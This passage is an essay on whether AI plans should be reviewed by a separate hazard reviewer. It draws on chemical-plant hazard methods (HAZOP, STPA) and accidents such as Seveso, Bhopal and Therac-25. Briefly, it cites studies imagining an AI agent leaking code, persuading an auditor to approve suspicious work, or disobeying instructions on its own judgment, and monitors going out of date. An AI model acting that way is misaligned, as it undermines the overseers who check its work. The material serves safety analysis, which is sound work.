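| 1 in 100 | 96% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.6% |

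If only one plan in 1,000 is safe, the reviewer would have to let through no more than about one hazardous plan in 10,000 to get the chance back down to 20 percent.

Nobody knows which row real planners would belong in. Ngo objected that Wentworth's argument should apply equally to beating a grandmaster at chess, yet chess programs do this without harming anyone. Wentworth had not explained what makes curing cancer different. One reply was that a chess program searches only through chess moves, so it can't find a plan that involves drugging its opponent. This suggests restricting what a planner can propose. A planner that can only arrange pipes, pumps and valves may still design a dangerous reactor, but it can't propose bribing the inspector.

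Some work is hard to restrict in this way, or even to write down as a plan. Another commenter gave the example of biological research, where each experiment depends on the results of the last. A plan that covered every possible result would have too many branches to store, let alone review. The planner would have to write something like "do experiments and follow up on the results", and the reviewer would then need to judge whoever or whatever does the following up. Drexler's small steps would help, because a reviewer could look at each experiment as it came up, but the review would have to continue for as long as the research did.

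### Whether the work comes apart

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) doubted that many complex tasks could be divided among separate services, as Drexler proposed. Ngo's example was writing the comments themselves, which required keeping an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revising it along the way. Ngo found it hard to see how one service could do the understanding while another did the writing. Ngo also thought that powerful services would be hard to make safe individually, and that weak ones would be hard to combine into anything that could compete with a single, unified system. Still, Ngo expected AI services to replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built one system that could do everything, and thought that a superintelligence made of services would be less likely to cause a catastrophe than a unified one.

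Planning and hazard review are probably easier to separate than understanding and writing, because the planner can hand the reviewer a written plan. But even a HAZOP team includes the designer.

Soares raised a harsher version of Ngo's objection. He expected that if developers split AI into services, either none of the parts would be intelligent enough to matter, or one would be, and developers would face the whole problem of making a powerful AI safe in that part. By this argument, developers who add a reviewer still have to make the planner safe.

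David Dalrymple, known as davidad, has responded to Soares's objection as it applies to a related proposal. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* set out an early version, which the Safeguarded AI research program has since largely replaced. *Gaia Network* summarizes it as a plan in which AI systems would help build a detailed simulation of the world, and developers would train an AI inside it and formally verify there that the AI avoids catastrophes. Dalrymple answered that the powerful part would be in the engineering stage, where formal specifications would keep it directed at the right goal. Developers would use model-checking, a mathematical way of testing whether a system can ever violate its specification. Dalrymple conceded that this would "route around the central problem" if the problem was to build an AI that humanity could happily defer to forever, and called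 the plan a compromise for a world with little time left.

davidad thus accepts that one part will be powerful enough to be dangerous, and relies on proof where other proposals rely on a reviewer's judgment. A proof is more reliable than an opinion, but it covers only what the specification forbids and what the simulation includes. Model-checking might establish that the fusion generator never leaks radiation into the garage. It could rule out the bomb only if somebody had thought to put bombs in the specification, and had included in the simulation a neighbor who takes the generator apart.

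## The case for making hazard analysis part of the design work

A reviewer may find every hazard in a design but find them too late. Once the designers have chosen the chemicals, temperatures and vessel sizes, the remaining remedies are mostly alarms, valves and barriers. Many safety engineers therefore want designers to look for hazards while still deciding what to build, and regard the review of a finished design as the weaker safeguard.

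### What you don't have, can't leak

Trevor Kletz, the ICI adviser who championed HAZOP, also criticized the way engineers used it. In *Inherently Safer Plants*, he wrote that they usually found the hazards, often with a HAZOP, and then added equipment to control them. An *inherently safer* design avoids the hazards instead, an idea Kletz summarized as "What you don't have, can't leak". The designer uses less of a dangerous material, replaces it with a safer one, runs the process under milder conditions, or drops a dangerous operation.

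The plant at Flixborough made its product by reacting cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, with air. Only a little of the cyclohexane reacted on each pass, so the plant kept recirculating the rest, hot and under pressure. The disaster began when the temporary pipe failed, but Murphy and Ackroyd point out in *Flixborough 50 Years On* that the consequences would have been much less severe if the plant had held less cyclohexane or had kept it below its normal boiling point. A designer could have made the disaster less severe by cutting the quantity, without foreseeing that the pipe would fail.

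Bhopal, in India, is the other standard example. In December 1984 a pesticide plant there released 41 metric tons of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical, according to *The export of hazardous industries in 2015*. *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* reports that the leak killed more than 3,800 people. Methyl isocyanate was an intermediate, a substance the plant used up in making its product, and Kletz considered the stock convenient but not essential. The plant's managers had also cut back on maintaining its protective equipment, which included refrigeration for the stored chemical.

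In CEP (2012), the magazine of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, Dennis Hendershot divides safety measures into inherent, passive, active and procedural. Fire insulation is passive because nothing has to switch it on, whereas a sprinkler is active. Kletz noted that insulation can fall off and a sprinkler's valve may not open, but a material that doesn't burn needs neither insulation nor sprinklers. Hendershot considers inherent and passive measures the most reliable, but thinks a plant needs all four kinds.

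Added protection sometimes works. In August 2008 an explosion at a plant in Institute, West Virginia, killed two workers and threw debris at a 6,700-gallon tank of methyl isocyanate. A steel blast mat protected the tank, according to the National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012). Murphy and Ackroyd credit an earlier risk assessment that had identified a nearby explosion as a danger to the tank. Hazard analysis may therefore have prevented a far worse accident, even though the plant continued to store the chemical.

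### The same hazard, early and late

In 1976 a chemical reactor at Seveso, Italy, overheated and released a cloud containing dioxin. The process had a maximum operating temperature of 160 °C, but the plant heated it with steam at 300 °C. According to Rogers and Hallam's *A Chemical Approach to Inherent Safety*, the reactor's hot upper walls probably warmed the top layer of the mixture to about 185 °C while nobody was attending it, starting a runaway reaction.

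A reviewer of the finished plant could have asked for a temperature alarm, an automatic steam valve, or a tank to catch whatever escaped, but any of these could fail. Steam at 160 to 180 °C would have prevented the accident without them, because it could not have heated the mixture to 185 °C.

The invented reactor allows a similar comparison in numbers. Its HAZOP team proposed an alarm and an automatic injection of inhibitor, and assumed that the ingredients would not run out during a loss of cooling. A designer who knew of the hazard early enough could make sure that they did. Warming the 6,000 kilograms of liquid from 80 °C to the danger point of 110 °C takes

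6,000 × 2 × 30 = 360,000 kilojoules.

Suppose the designer has one ingredient added slowly enough that the unreacted material in the vessel can never give off more than 240,000 kilojoules. If the cooling and the feed stop together, the temperature can rise by at most 20 degrees, to 100 °C. The reaction may speed up as the liquid warms, but that would only bring the liquid to 100 °C sooner. Rogers and Hallam recommend choosing addition times on this principle.

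The valve that should stop the glycerine feed to a nitroglycerine reactor might stick. Modern plants address this by using a jet of acid to suck in the glycerine, so when the acid slows down, the glycerine slows in proportion, without any control system. The older process took two hours instead of two minutes, and reacted about a tonne at a time while an operator watched the temperature.

A designer who didn't know that the solvent decomposes would be unlikely to think of limiting the feed, so for this designers need the same knowledge as a HAZOP team. But some design choices reduce the harm from reactions that nobody knows about. The reactor at T2 Laboratories normally ran at 50 pounds per square inch, and its safety disc was set to burst at 400. By the time the pressure got that high, nobody could have stopped the second reaction. Murphy and Ackroyd argue that if the vessel had vented,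 or even broken, at a lower pressure, the explosion would have released much less energy.

### Removing one hazard and adding another

After the disaster, the Flixborough plant switched to making its product from phenol, which was less hazardous. But making phenol usually involves another oxidation, so Rogers and Hallam suspect the change may simply have moved the hazard elsewhere.

In *Safer Design*, Dalzell and Willing of the oil company BP Amoco question the emphasis on small quantities. A plant with smaller vessels may have more places to leak and cope less well with disturbances, and less than 500 kilograms of hydrocarbons can cause a major explosion. They would prefer a plant that holds more but is less likely to leak.

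Simple rules don't settle these trade-offs. Hydrogen is notoriously explosive, yet Rogers and Hallam prefer it to hydrazine for one reaction. If the catalyst stopped working for a while, hydrazine could build up in the reactor and later react all at once, whereas very little hydrogen can accumulate. In another case, a draft process included a final safety step that used sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach, to destroy toxic sulfur compounds. The hypochlorite would have reacted with methanol in the mixture to form an explosive, so the company redesigned the process to work without methanol.

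### Why the analysis comes late

Dalzell and Willing describe how hazard analysis became separate from design. After Flixborough and the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, new laws required formal safety assessments. Specialists did these after most of the design was fixed, when there was little scope for reducing hazards at their source. Designers could also treat compliance with a code as proof of safety. Dalzell and Willing cite a ferry walkway at Ramsgate, England, that collapsed in 1994, killing six people. Lloyd's Register, an outside body, had approved the design. A ledge under the end of the walkway would have made it fail safely at very little cost. Dalzell and Willing want every designer to ask, with each decision, what the hazard is and how to reduce it, though they admit that the benefits are hard to measure.

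A review can also lead to a better basic design. *Using the HAZOP Study and LOPA to Generate Ideas* (2011) recommends using HAZOP this way, but warns that engineers rarely return to inherently safer options once detailed design has begun. Hendershot thinks the best opportunities to make a design inherently safer come early, but that it is never too late to look for them.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

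Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, gives another reason for starting early, which is that in many accidents every part works as its designers specified. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) retells one that Kletz had described. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of cooling water to its condenser. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should leave all its settings as they were and sound an alarm. One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water, so it kept the water flow low. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air.

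An FMEA of the valves, pumps and computer could easily have missed this, because none of them failed. The requirement to freeze the settings was wrong before anyone wrote the program. Leveson therefore wants analysts to start at the concept stage, before there are parts to list, and to produce safety requirements that guide the design as it becomes more detailed.

Her theory treats safety as a problem of control. In this theory, an accident happens when a system's controllers fail to keep it within safe limits (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025, *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*). A controller may be a computer, an operator, a manager or a regulator.

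STPA, the method based on this theory, has four steps. The reactor in Leveson's example shows how they work.

1. **Define the losses and hazards.** The loss to prevent is harm to people from a chemical release. The hazard is an overheated reactor. Turning the hazard around gives a constraint, which is that the reactor must stay below a certain temperature.
2. **Draw the control structure.** The computer controls the catalyst and the water, sensors report back to it, and operators receive its alarms and can intervene.
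3. **Look for unsafe control actions.** The analysts take each command and ask how it could lead to the hazard, using a short list of prompts much like guide words.
4. **Find out why an unsafe action might occur.** The reason could be a broken sensor, a misinformed operator or, as here, a bad rule.

For the command to increase the cooling water, the third step might give this table:

| The command is | Possible result |
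|---|---|
| Not given | Water stays low after the catalyst enters, and the reactor overheats |
| Given when it does harm | The mixture gets too cold, so unreacted material builds up |
| Given too late or in the wrong order | The reaction speeds up before the extra water arrives |
| Stopped too soon | Water drops back while the reaction is still giving off heat |

In the fourth step, the analysts would ask why the computer might not increase the cooling water, and one answer is the freezing rule. Before anyone programmed the computer, they could then require it to stop the catalyst and increase the cooling when a fault occurs. This is easy to see after the accident, but analysts who didn't know the story would still have to think of a fault occurring between the two commands.

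### How STPA compares with the older methods

In their 2018 handbook on STPA, Leveson and John Thomas report that in comparisons STPA found every cause that traditional methods found and many more, often involving software or accidents in which no component failed. They helped develop STPA, so independent comparisons are stronger evidence. In one such comparison, Sulaman and colleagues applied both FMEA and STPA to a collision-avoidance system for cars and found that the two methods gave similar results.

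*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites a trial at Google in which two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to the reliability of a service. The report on the trial, which Thomas co-wrote, concluded that the analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents if Google had done it at the start. This suggests that STPA finds real problems, but it isn't evidence that STPA finds more of them than a HAZOP would.

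Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, show how STPA can shape a design. They considered a chatbot that recommends hiking trails and used a language model to help list hazards, such as recommending a trail in dangerous conditions. The chatbot had few controls to analyze, so they used STPA to invent some, such as monitoring and user feedback, then looked for weaknesses in them. For example, data scientists might switch to a new version of the model too soon because they trusted its improvements and hadn't checked how it worked with the trail database. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that STPA normally takes a lot of time and expertise, which few software teams can spare.

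### A planner that looks for its own hazards

For AI plans, the engineers' position implies that the planner should model side effects itself, with a separate reviewer as the second line of defense. The planner would then compare possible plans by their hazards as well as by how well they reach the goal. In the Philadelphia test, a planner that considered who reads a form could have made up a harmless task for the page. The test's designers could also have removed the hazard by giving the model saved copies of webpages, which can't send anything to the police, whereas the validation step Anthropic added is more like an alarm. But a test on saved copies may reveal less about how a model behaves on the live internet.

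*Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an AI agent stop after planning and ask what would happen if it carried out all the proposed actions, what would happen if one failed, and whether the result would violate a policy. Separate critic agents would also watch for steps that look harmless but are dangerous together. The paper doesn't test the proposal.

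Part of the engineers' argument applies poorly to AI, because a planner can rewrite a plan in minutes, even when the review comes late. But the planner still has to find a safer plan, and a list of hazards covers only what is wrong with the current one. If a planner were told that the Seveso reactor could overheat but didn't understand why, it might add an alarm and keep the 300 °C steam. The reviewer could suggest cooler steam, but it would then be doing part of the design work.

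### What STPA turned up in AI systems

Mylius applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety case for an imaginary AI company. In the sketch, an AI agent of unknown trustworthiness helps with research and might leak confidential code. Automatic monitors and a human auditor check its work, and a safety team can shut it down. Mylius asked how each of these controls could become unsafe. The safety team might shut the agent down too late, for example, because of pressure to finish important research or because the team lacked the authority to overrule the research managers. Analyzing the AI model alone would not reveal this lack of authority, which is similar to that of NASA's engineers before the loss of Columbia.

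In other scenarios, the agent persuades an auditor to approve suspicious work, or a software reset fails and nobody checks. The scenarios therefore included human and organizational causes as well as technical ones. Mylius doesn't claim that only STPA could have found them, and the sketch wasn't meant to be exhaustive. The analysis used no internal data from a real company, so it can't show how common these weaknesses are.

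In December 2025, Barrett and colleagues tried to make such analyses easier to repeat by drawing up a table that links features of AI, such as deception or speed, to ways people could lose control of it. They applied the table to an imaginary intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to search chat messages for bomb threats. The exercise suggested that staff might miscalculate the agent's error rate from their samples, keep relying on the agent after it had made mistakes, or add a keyword that made it worse at recognizing threats overall.

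The table covers only a simple arrangement in which people oversee a system that is already running. Barrett and colleagues left out groups of interacting AI agents, did not compare STPA with other methods, and call it an open question whether their approach would work for superintelligent AI. Both projects examined the organization around an AI system, and neither tested whether a planner writes safer plans when it analyzes the hazards itself.

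### Knowledge and leniency

A planner needs more knowledge to foresee hazards, and some defenders of separation consider that knowledge dangerous in itself. To foresee that a false tip would waste detectives' time, a planner must know how detectives treat tips, which would also help it mislead them. An agent would probably also need some understanding of people to persuade Mylius's auditor. Barrett and colleagues list an AI's advantage over its overseers in "breadth and depth of knowledge and reasoning" among the causes of lost control. In one of their scenarios, an AI that shares its overseers' aims disobeys an instruction because it sees that obeying would be dangerous.

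These are imagined cases, and the extra knowledge need not help with manipulation. A planner of chemical plants could know a lot about runaway reactions and nothing about detectives. A general-purpose planner probably knows about both already, and telling it to ignore side effects would not remove that knowledge.

The other objection is that people judge their own work leniently. In a 2012 study by Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely, people who had folded an origami figure were willing to pay about 23 cents for it, while other people offered about 5 cents. The study measured how much people like what they make and didn't test how well they spot its dangers, but someone who overrates a design may not look very hard for reasons to reject it. Bellay and colleagues warn that an AI agent that keeps working from its own output may drift into a biased view, though they offer no measurements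 of this.

Like the engineers' position, this is a good reason to keep a separate reviewer, but it is a weaker reason to excuse the planner from looking for hazards. Dalzell and Willing found that when designers had enough time, freedom and encouragement, they found many ways to make conventional designs safer. But those designers were looking for improvements, which is easier to do honestly than certifying that one's own design is safe.

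## How much of the world the reviewer has to model

Before a HAZOP team first meets, other people have drawn the plant, defined its boundaries and collected data on its chemicals. A reviewer of AI plans may get none of this information, and would then have to find it out before asking many useful questions. How much the reviewer has to find out largely determines whether separating the planner from the reviewer reduces the total knowledge needed.

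### What a hazard team gets ready-made

A US Department of Energy handbook, DOE (2004), divides a hazard analysis into eleven tasks. Managers do the first six before the team starts work. This includes setting the boundary of the process, which must include any connected equipment whose failure could release a dangerous chemical somewhere else.

The team also gets the drawings, along with the file of chemical data and safe limits that American law requires. It can use a grid to check the chemicals two at a time, which means 45 pairs for ten chemicals. The analysis has to cover earlier incidents that could have become catastrophes. If the plant is new, the managers can bring in somebody who has worked at a similar one.

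Plans for other kinds of work usually come with much less:

| What a HAZOP team gets | Plan for a business | Plan for a laboratory | Plan for a software system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawings | An organization chart, which leaves out how people really work | A written protocol, but rarely a list of everything else in the room | The code itself, but often no map of who relies on it |
| A boundary | None, since customers, rivals and regulators all react | The laboratory walls, unless something leaves the building | Unclear if other programs use the same data |
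| Data on materials | No data sheets for people | Good for common chemicals, missing for new ones | Manuals, often out of date |
| Accident records | Scattered, and firms rarely publicize their failures | Some, mostly for well-known dangers | Good for published security flaws, patchy for the rest |

The lack of a set boundary on what to analyze probably causes the most trouble. The danger of Wentworth's fusion generator, for example, showed up only once the analysis included the publication of the design. Managers decide what a chemical plant's hazard analysis will cover before the team meets, but the reviewer of a business plan has to decide this during the review, and can hardly do so without already having some idea of where the harm might occur.

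Even software made for chemical plants depends on the ready-made material. In *Evaluation of AI-assisted HAZOP Software Tools*, Elhosary, Moselhi and Bucur (2024) examined 18 programs and found only two that used AI. In one of them, SALUS HAZOP AI, the user describes the process and equipment at a node, and a language model suggests relevant incidents, questions for the team and a partly completed worksheet. Its output was sometimes made up, and was less accurate when the plant differed from the examples it had. The other, Kairos HAZOP Assistant, starts from the piping diagrams and equipment details, and users still needed experienced people for complicated cases.

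Language models have improved a great deal since then, so the complaints about accuracy may be out of date. But the models still need input, because they have no way to determine a plant's layout unless someone provides it.

### Moving a hospital's records

Suppose a hospital asks an AI system to plan the move of its patient records to new software. The planner returns five steps:

1. On Friday at 6 p.m., export every patient record from the old system.
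2. Convert the records to the new system's format.
3. Load them into the new system and check that the number of records matches.
4. On Sunday at 6 a.m., switch all staff to the new system.
5. Thirty days later, delete the old system.

Every step serves the stated goal, and a competent engineer could carry the plan out. A reviewer who treats each step as a node and goes through the guide words might write down these deviations, among others. The last column contains what the reviewer has to know and can't learn from the plan:

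| Step | Deviation | What could happen | Knowledge the plan lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | PART OF: some records stay behind | The cancer ward loses its dosing schedules | The ward keeps them in its own spreadsheet |
| 1 | EARLY: the export ends long before the switch | Weekend patients have no record on Sunday | Hospitals admit patients at weekends |
| 2 | OTHER THAN: an allergy arrives as an ordinary note | The software gives no warning when a doctor prescribes the drug | Which field the new software checks |
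| 2 | MORE: a dose becomes a thousand times too large | A nurse gives an overdose | Which unit each system assumes |
| 3 | AS WELL AS: a record picks up another patient's entries | A doctor treats the wrong illness | How many patients share a name and birth date |
| 4 | NO: staff can't log in | Wards have no records at all | Whether the wards keep paper copies |
| 4 | LATE: the switch runs into the morning drug round | Nurses miss doses or repeat them | When the nurses give out drugs |
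| 4 | REVERSE: the hospital has to go back to the old system | It loses everything entered since Sunday | Whether the new system can export to the old one |
| 5 | BEFORE: deletion precedes the last use of the old system | Laboratory results go nowhere | Which machines still send results there |
| 5 | MORE: deletion removes too much | The hospital destroys evidence | Which records the law or a lawsuit protects |

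The weekend gap is the easiest to find because the plan gives both times, 36 hours apart, and everyone knows hospitals don't close on Saturdays. The answers to the questions about allergies, units and going back are in the software makers' manuals. The law on keeping records is public, although the hospital's lawsuits may not be. The other five depend on facts about this hospital that perhaps nobody has written down.

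The safeguard in step 3 is weak because the number of records still matches if the software merges two patients into one and enters a third patient twice. To notice this, the reviewer needs some idea of how record systems fail, which a current language model would probably have. Its training data includes accounts of other hospitals' moves, so it may well flag the units and the allergies before anyone mentions them. But it can't infer from those accounts that the cancer ward uses a spreadsheet, at best only that wards often do such things.

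That may be enough, because the reviewer can ask, as a HAZOP team would, whether any ward keeps records outside the main system. The reviewer's model of the world can then be broad and rather shallow, as long as someone with the missing knowledge replies. At T2 Laboratories nobody had that knowledge, and only a laboratory test could have provided it.

How detailed the reviewer's model must be depends on the decision. Anyone can object to a missing allergy warning without knowing pharmacology. In the invented reactor, it was also easy to see that having no water was dangerous, but judging whether the alarm was good enough took a calculation. A rough model is enough when the harm is obvious or clearly absent. In cases between these, the reviewer needs a model about as detailed as a specialist's.

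### Whether two models are smaller than one

It is possible to test the claim about total world modeling by counting facts, though the numbers here are invented. Say the hospital's planner needs 60 facts to write a workable plan, and finding the hazards takes 100. Of these, 40 are the same, such as the formats of the records. A single careful planner would need

60 + 100 − 40 = 120 facts.

A separate planner and reviewer would need 60 and 100 facts, or 160 in total, because both have to know the 40 facts they share. Separation reduces the most that any one system must know from 120 to 100, but it increases the total by 40, the size of the overlap. The total could fall only if the reviewer could find the same hazards with fewer facts than the careful planner would have used, and nothing in the hospital example suggests that it could.

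The result changes if one reviewer serves many planners. Suppose five planners are working on the hospital's records, pharmacy, staffing, heating and billing. Each needs 60 facts of its own, and the same 100 facts about hazards apply to all five plans. Each planner again already knows 40 of those 100. Five careful planners would need 5 × 120 = 600 facts, while five narrow planners and one reviewer would need 5 × 60 + 100 = 400. This is probably the case in which separating review from planning saves the most knowledge. The saving depends on how many hazards the plans share, and they might share many in one building with the same patients and staff.

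Even then, the saving is smaller for AI than for people, because copies of one model all have the knowledge from its training. Somebody would have to supply only the local knowledge five times, such as the spreadsheet and the times of the drug round, and a shared file could do that too.

### What a review costs

A simple estimate of the time a HAZOP takes is

study time = nodes × deviations per node × minutes per deviation.

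Reviewing 40 nodes, with 20 deviations at each and 10 minutes for each deviation, would take a team about 133 hours, or more than four working weeks at six hours a day.

Published times are a little shorter. *Improving Analysis of Hazard & Risk Identification Workshops* (Turner, 2018) describes a HAZOP of an offshore platform that covered 24 nodes in about 58 hours, or 2 hours 25 minutes per node. Twelve people attended full-time, so the meetings took roughly 700 person-hours. In a second HAZOP, Turner timed every entry in the worksheet. The team made 201 entries in just over eleven and a half hours, or about three and a half minutes per entry. Each of the five nodes had about 40 entries, so a node took 2 hours 19 minutes on average. Earlier research that Turner cites found about three hours per node. At these rates, 40 nodes would take between 93 and 120 hours.

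The first node in the second study took more than four hours, while the others averaged under two. The earlier research also found that first nodes take about twice as long. Turner suspects the team hurried its nine-minute introduction to the node. Another likely reason is that people are still learning how the platform works, and can use what they learn at every later node. If so, the extra two hours or so are part of the time it takes to build a model of the platform.

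Preparation time is harder to estimate. DOE estimates 8 to 12 hours per drawing, and another 8 to write up the results. At that rate, preparation alone for the 71 drawings in Turner's first study would have taken between 570 and 850 hours, about as much time as the meetings. But in the same handbook's summary of HAZOP times, DOE allows only two to four days to prepare for a large process, followed by one to four weeks of meetings, so the rate per drawing clearly can't hold for big studies.

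Procedures seem to take longer to review than continuous plants. *Rules of Thumb for HAZOP Study Time Estimation*, from the company The Petro Solutions, allows two or three nodes a day for a continuous plant but only one or two steps a day for a procedure. At that rate, the hospital's five steps would take a human team two and a half to five days.

An AI reviewer would be much faster at asking the questions. Five steps and eleven guide words make 55 questions, and at ten seconds each it would finish in under ten minutes. But if 20 of them need an answer from somebody at the hospital, and each answer takes half an hour to get, the review takes ten more hours. The estimate for AI therefore needs a second term:

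review time = (nodes × deviations × minutes per deviation) + (missing facts × minutes per fact).

AI can nearly eliminate the first term, but the second shrinks only if someone gives the reviewer the documents, or access to the systems and people that have the answers.

### What a careless planner adds to the bill

If a plan fails its review, the planner has to write another. Let *q* be the probability that a plan passes, and suppose that each attempt is independent of the last. There is always one round, and with probability 1 − *q* the process starts again, so the expected number of rounds *R* satisfies

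*R* = 1 + (1 − *q*)*R*, which gives *R* = 1/*q*.

If each round takes 133 hours, the reviewer should expect to spend about 170 hours (1.25 rounds) when *q* = 0.8 and about 670 hours (five rounds) when *q* = 0.2. A planner with *q* = 0.2 has about an 11 percent chance of still not having passed after ten rounds.

A planner that ignores side effects lowers *q*, and even occasional lapses can lower it a lot. Suppose ten serious hazards are possible, and the reviewer finds every one that is present. If the planner avoids each hazard 98 percent of the time, its plans pass with probability 0.98^10, or 82 percent. If it avoids each one 85 percent of the time, they pass with probability 0.85^10, or 20 percent, so getting a plan that passes takes about four times as much reviewing.

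Real attempts aren't independent. A planner that learns why its plan failed should do better next time, and the reviewer may need to recheck only what has changed, although a repair can alter another row of the worksheet, as the non-return valve did in the reactor example. A planner that doesn't understand the objection may repeat the same kind of mistake. If it keeps learning from objections, it will learn about the drug round, then the laboratory machines, then the lawsuits, and after enough attempts it will have much of the knowledge that separation was supposed to spare it.

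A reviewer that overlooks most hazards also passes most plans, so a high *q* is not in itself a good sign. The same effect makes it tempting to save money by having the reviewer model less.

### A footbridge that nobody modeled half-built

On March 15, 2018, a footbridge under construction at Florida International University in Miami fell onto the road below, killing a worker and five people in vehicles. The 174-foot span gave way at a joint near its north end, where a diagonal and an upright concrete member met the deck. FIGG Bridge Engineers had designed the bridge, and another firm, Louis Berger, had reviewed and certified the design.

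According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019), FIGG at first planned to have one of its own offices do the review. In June 2016, Florida's transportation department told FIGG that it needed an independent firm. Louis Berger asked for $110,000 and ten weeks for a review that would include the joints, and warned that a cheaper bid might mean less effort. Two competitors bid $85,000 and $63,000. Louis Berger then agreed to do the work for $61,000 in seven weeks, with no change to the written scope.

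Like a British Category 3 checker, Louis Berger built its own computer model. It modeled the finished bridge as one structure, including the forces in the members but not the joints between them or the stages of construction. The reviewing engineer told investigators that analyzing the stages would have taken much more time than the firms had agreed on. The engineer had also suggested analyzing the joints, but Louis Berger and the designer did not agree on the money or time for it.

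The bridge never reached the state in the model. The main span stood on temporary supports, then rode on transporters, and then rested on its piers, and the forces on the joint changed each time. The sideways push at the joint reversed direction while the span was on the transporters. A crack appeared when workers removed the temporary supports. It grew much worse once the span was on its piers and workers had released the tension in steel rods inside the diagonal.

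FIGG decided to tighten the rods again. This pressed the joint together but also pushed the diagonal sideways along the deck. Because the diagonal rose at only about 32 degrees, the sideways push was about 1.6 times the clamping force (1/tan 32°). The span fell during this work. FIGG had not considered the tightening a change to the design, so no outside engineer reviewed it, though the NTSB concluded that one should have.

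The probable cause was the designers' errors in calculating the joint's load and strength, and NTSB lists the inadequate review as a contributing cause. The low fee doesn't fully explain the inadequate review. Florida had never qualified Louis Berger to review complex concrete bridges, although the state's website wrongly listed the firm as qualified. The standards for the review called for an analysis of the construction stages but did not explicitly require a check of every joint. NTSB thinks such a requirement might have prevented the collapse.

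A reviewer of the hospital plan could make a similar mistake by checking only that the new system will work on Monday. The reviewer would then overlook the patients who arrive between Friday evening and Sunday morning. People can be harmed in any state the plan passes through between its first step and its last, so the reviewer needs to model those states as well as the result.

### A radiation machine without its software

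The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Between 1985 and 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients, and at least three of them died. Leveson later investigated the accidents with Clark Turner.

The company had done a safety analysis in 1983, using a fault tree. It included failures of the computer's hardware but not mistakes in its program. The analysts assumed that testing had removed most programming errors, and noted that software doesn't wear out. They put the probability that the computer would select the wrong beam energy at one in 100 billion.

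Earlier machines had separate hardware to stop a dangerous beam, whereas the Therac-25 left more of this protection to software. In two of the accidents, the operator had entered the code for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to the code for electrons. The program missed part of the correction, and the machine fired a beam of the strength needed to make X-rays with nothing in place to weaken it. No part had failed, and the tiny probability was only an estimate of how often the hardware would go wrong.

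In both cases somebody chose what to leave out. Louis Berger knew that its model had no joints, and the Therac-25 analysts wrote down their reasons for excluding programming errors. Reviewers could, with little effort, list what their model excludes next to the hazards they found. A hospital manager can work out what to ask next from "we did not examine how the wards work at weekends", but not from a certificate alone.

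### When an AI system carries out the plan

If an AI system will carry out the plan as well as write it, the reviewer also has to predict what that system will do. Colin Chambers, of the science division of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, points out in *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (2025) that engineers developed HAZOP for equipment that behaves the same way every time. Chambers therefore proposes extra guide words, including MISINTERPRETATION, OVERCONFIDENCE and DRIFT. The paper's example is a driverless factory vehicle that steers by camera and laser. It might mistake a shiny floor for open space, or overestimate the gap beside an obstacle and try to squeeze through.

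The worksheet is conceptual and doesn't record a real study, but the guide words are easy to apply to AI plans. An AI agent converting the hospital's records might enter "NKA" ("no known allergies") as the name of a drug to avoid. To anticipate this error, the reviewer has to know something about language models as well as hospitals. DRIFT is the most awkward of the three because it means that the system's performance changes as its surroundings do, so an accurate model of the system may not stay accurate.

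A reviewer can analyze some hazards without inside knowledge. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied an imaginary AI company whose engineers use an AI agent to write code. They decided against HAZOP because it assumes well-defined nodes with a clear intent and no adversary. Instead they used STPA and two related methods, STECA and FRAM. STECA looks for missing responsibilities in a description of how an organization is supposed to work. FRAM looks for ways in which ordinary variations in people's work could combine to cause trouble even though nothing has failed.

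The analysts had only public material, such as laws and the safety documents of leading AI companies. They had worried that this would not be enough, but it was less of a problem than they expected. Using STECA alone, they found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. For example, the documents name someone who can expand a model's use but no one who can pause or restrict it, even though they describe that power.

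Carlucci and colleagues conclude only that an outsider can't tell whether the companies have such people. To find out which hazards are real, a reviewer would need records that only the companies have, such as how long alerts wait for attention and how many exceptions to the rules have accumulated. They also don't rank the hazards, because the public record isn't enough to estimate how likely or severe each one is. In the hospital example, too, general knowledge and public documents were enough to ask good questions, but many of the answers were available only inside the hospital.

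FRAM also identified some ways a reviewer's picture of the system could go out of date. When a company replaces its AI model, the monitors are still tuned to the old one. As the agent writes more of the code, reviewers come to judge what is normal by the agent's own work. As the volume of code grows, a fixed number of reviewers can give less attention to each change. These are predictions from the structure of the imaginary company, and the study has no data on whether they happen.

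One of its recommendations would give outsiders the missing facts. Companies would publish summary figures and let a designated auditor see the full records in confidence. The auditor would then begin with something like the file a HAZOP team receives, though the company would still compile it.

### Trying a step on a copy

A reviewer can also predict the effects of one action at a time, just before it happens, as Bengio and colleagues intend their guardrail to do. The reviewer then needs an accurate picture of the present and only a short forecast. Just before step 5 of the hospital plan, for instance, network records would show whether any machine was still sending results to the old system. But a guardrail that looked only one step ahead would have let the Friday export through, because copying the records does no harm until 36 hours later, in combination with step 4.

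With software, testing a copy of the program can often replace some of the modeling, because the copy is a far better model of the program than any description. The hospital can load the converted records into a trial copy of the new system and compare a few hundred of them with the originals. Whoever compares them would probably notice doses a thousand times too large, even if no reviewer had thought about units.

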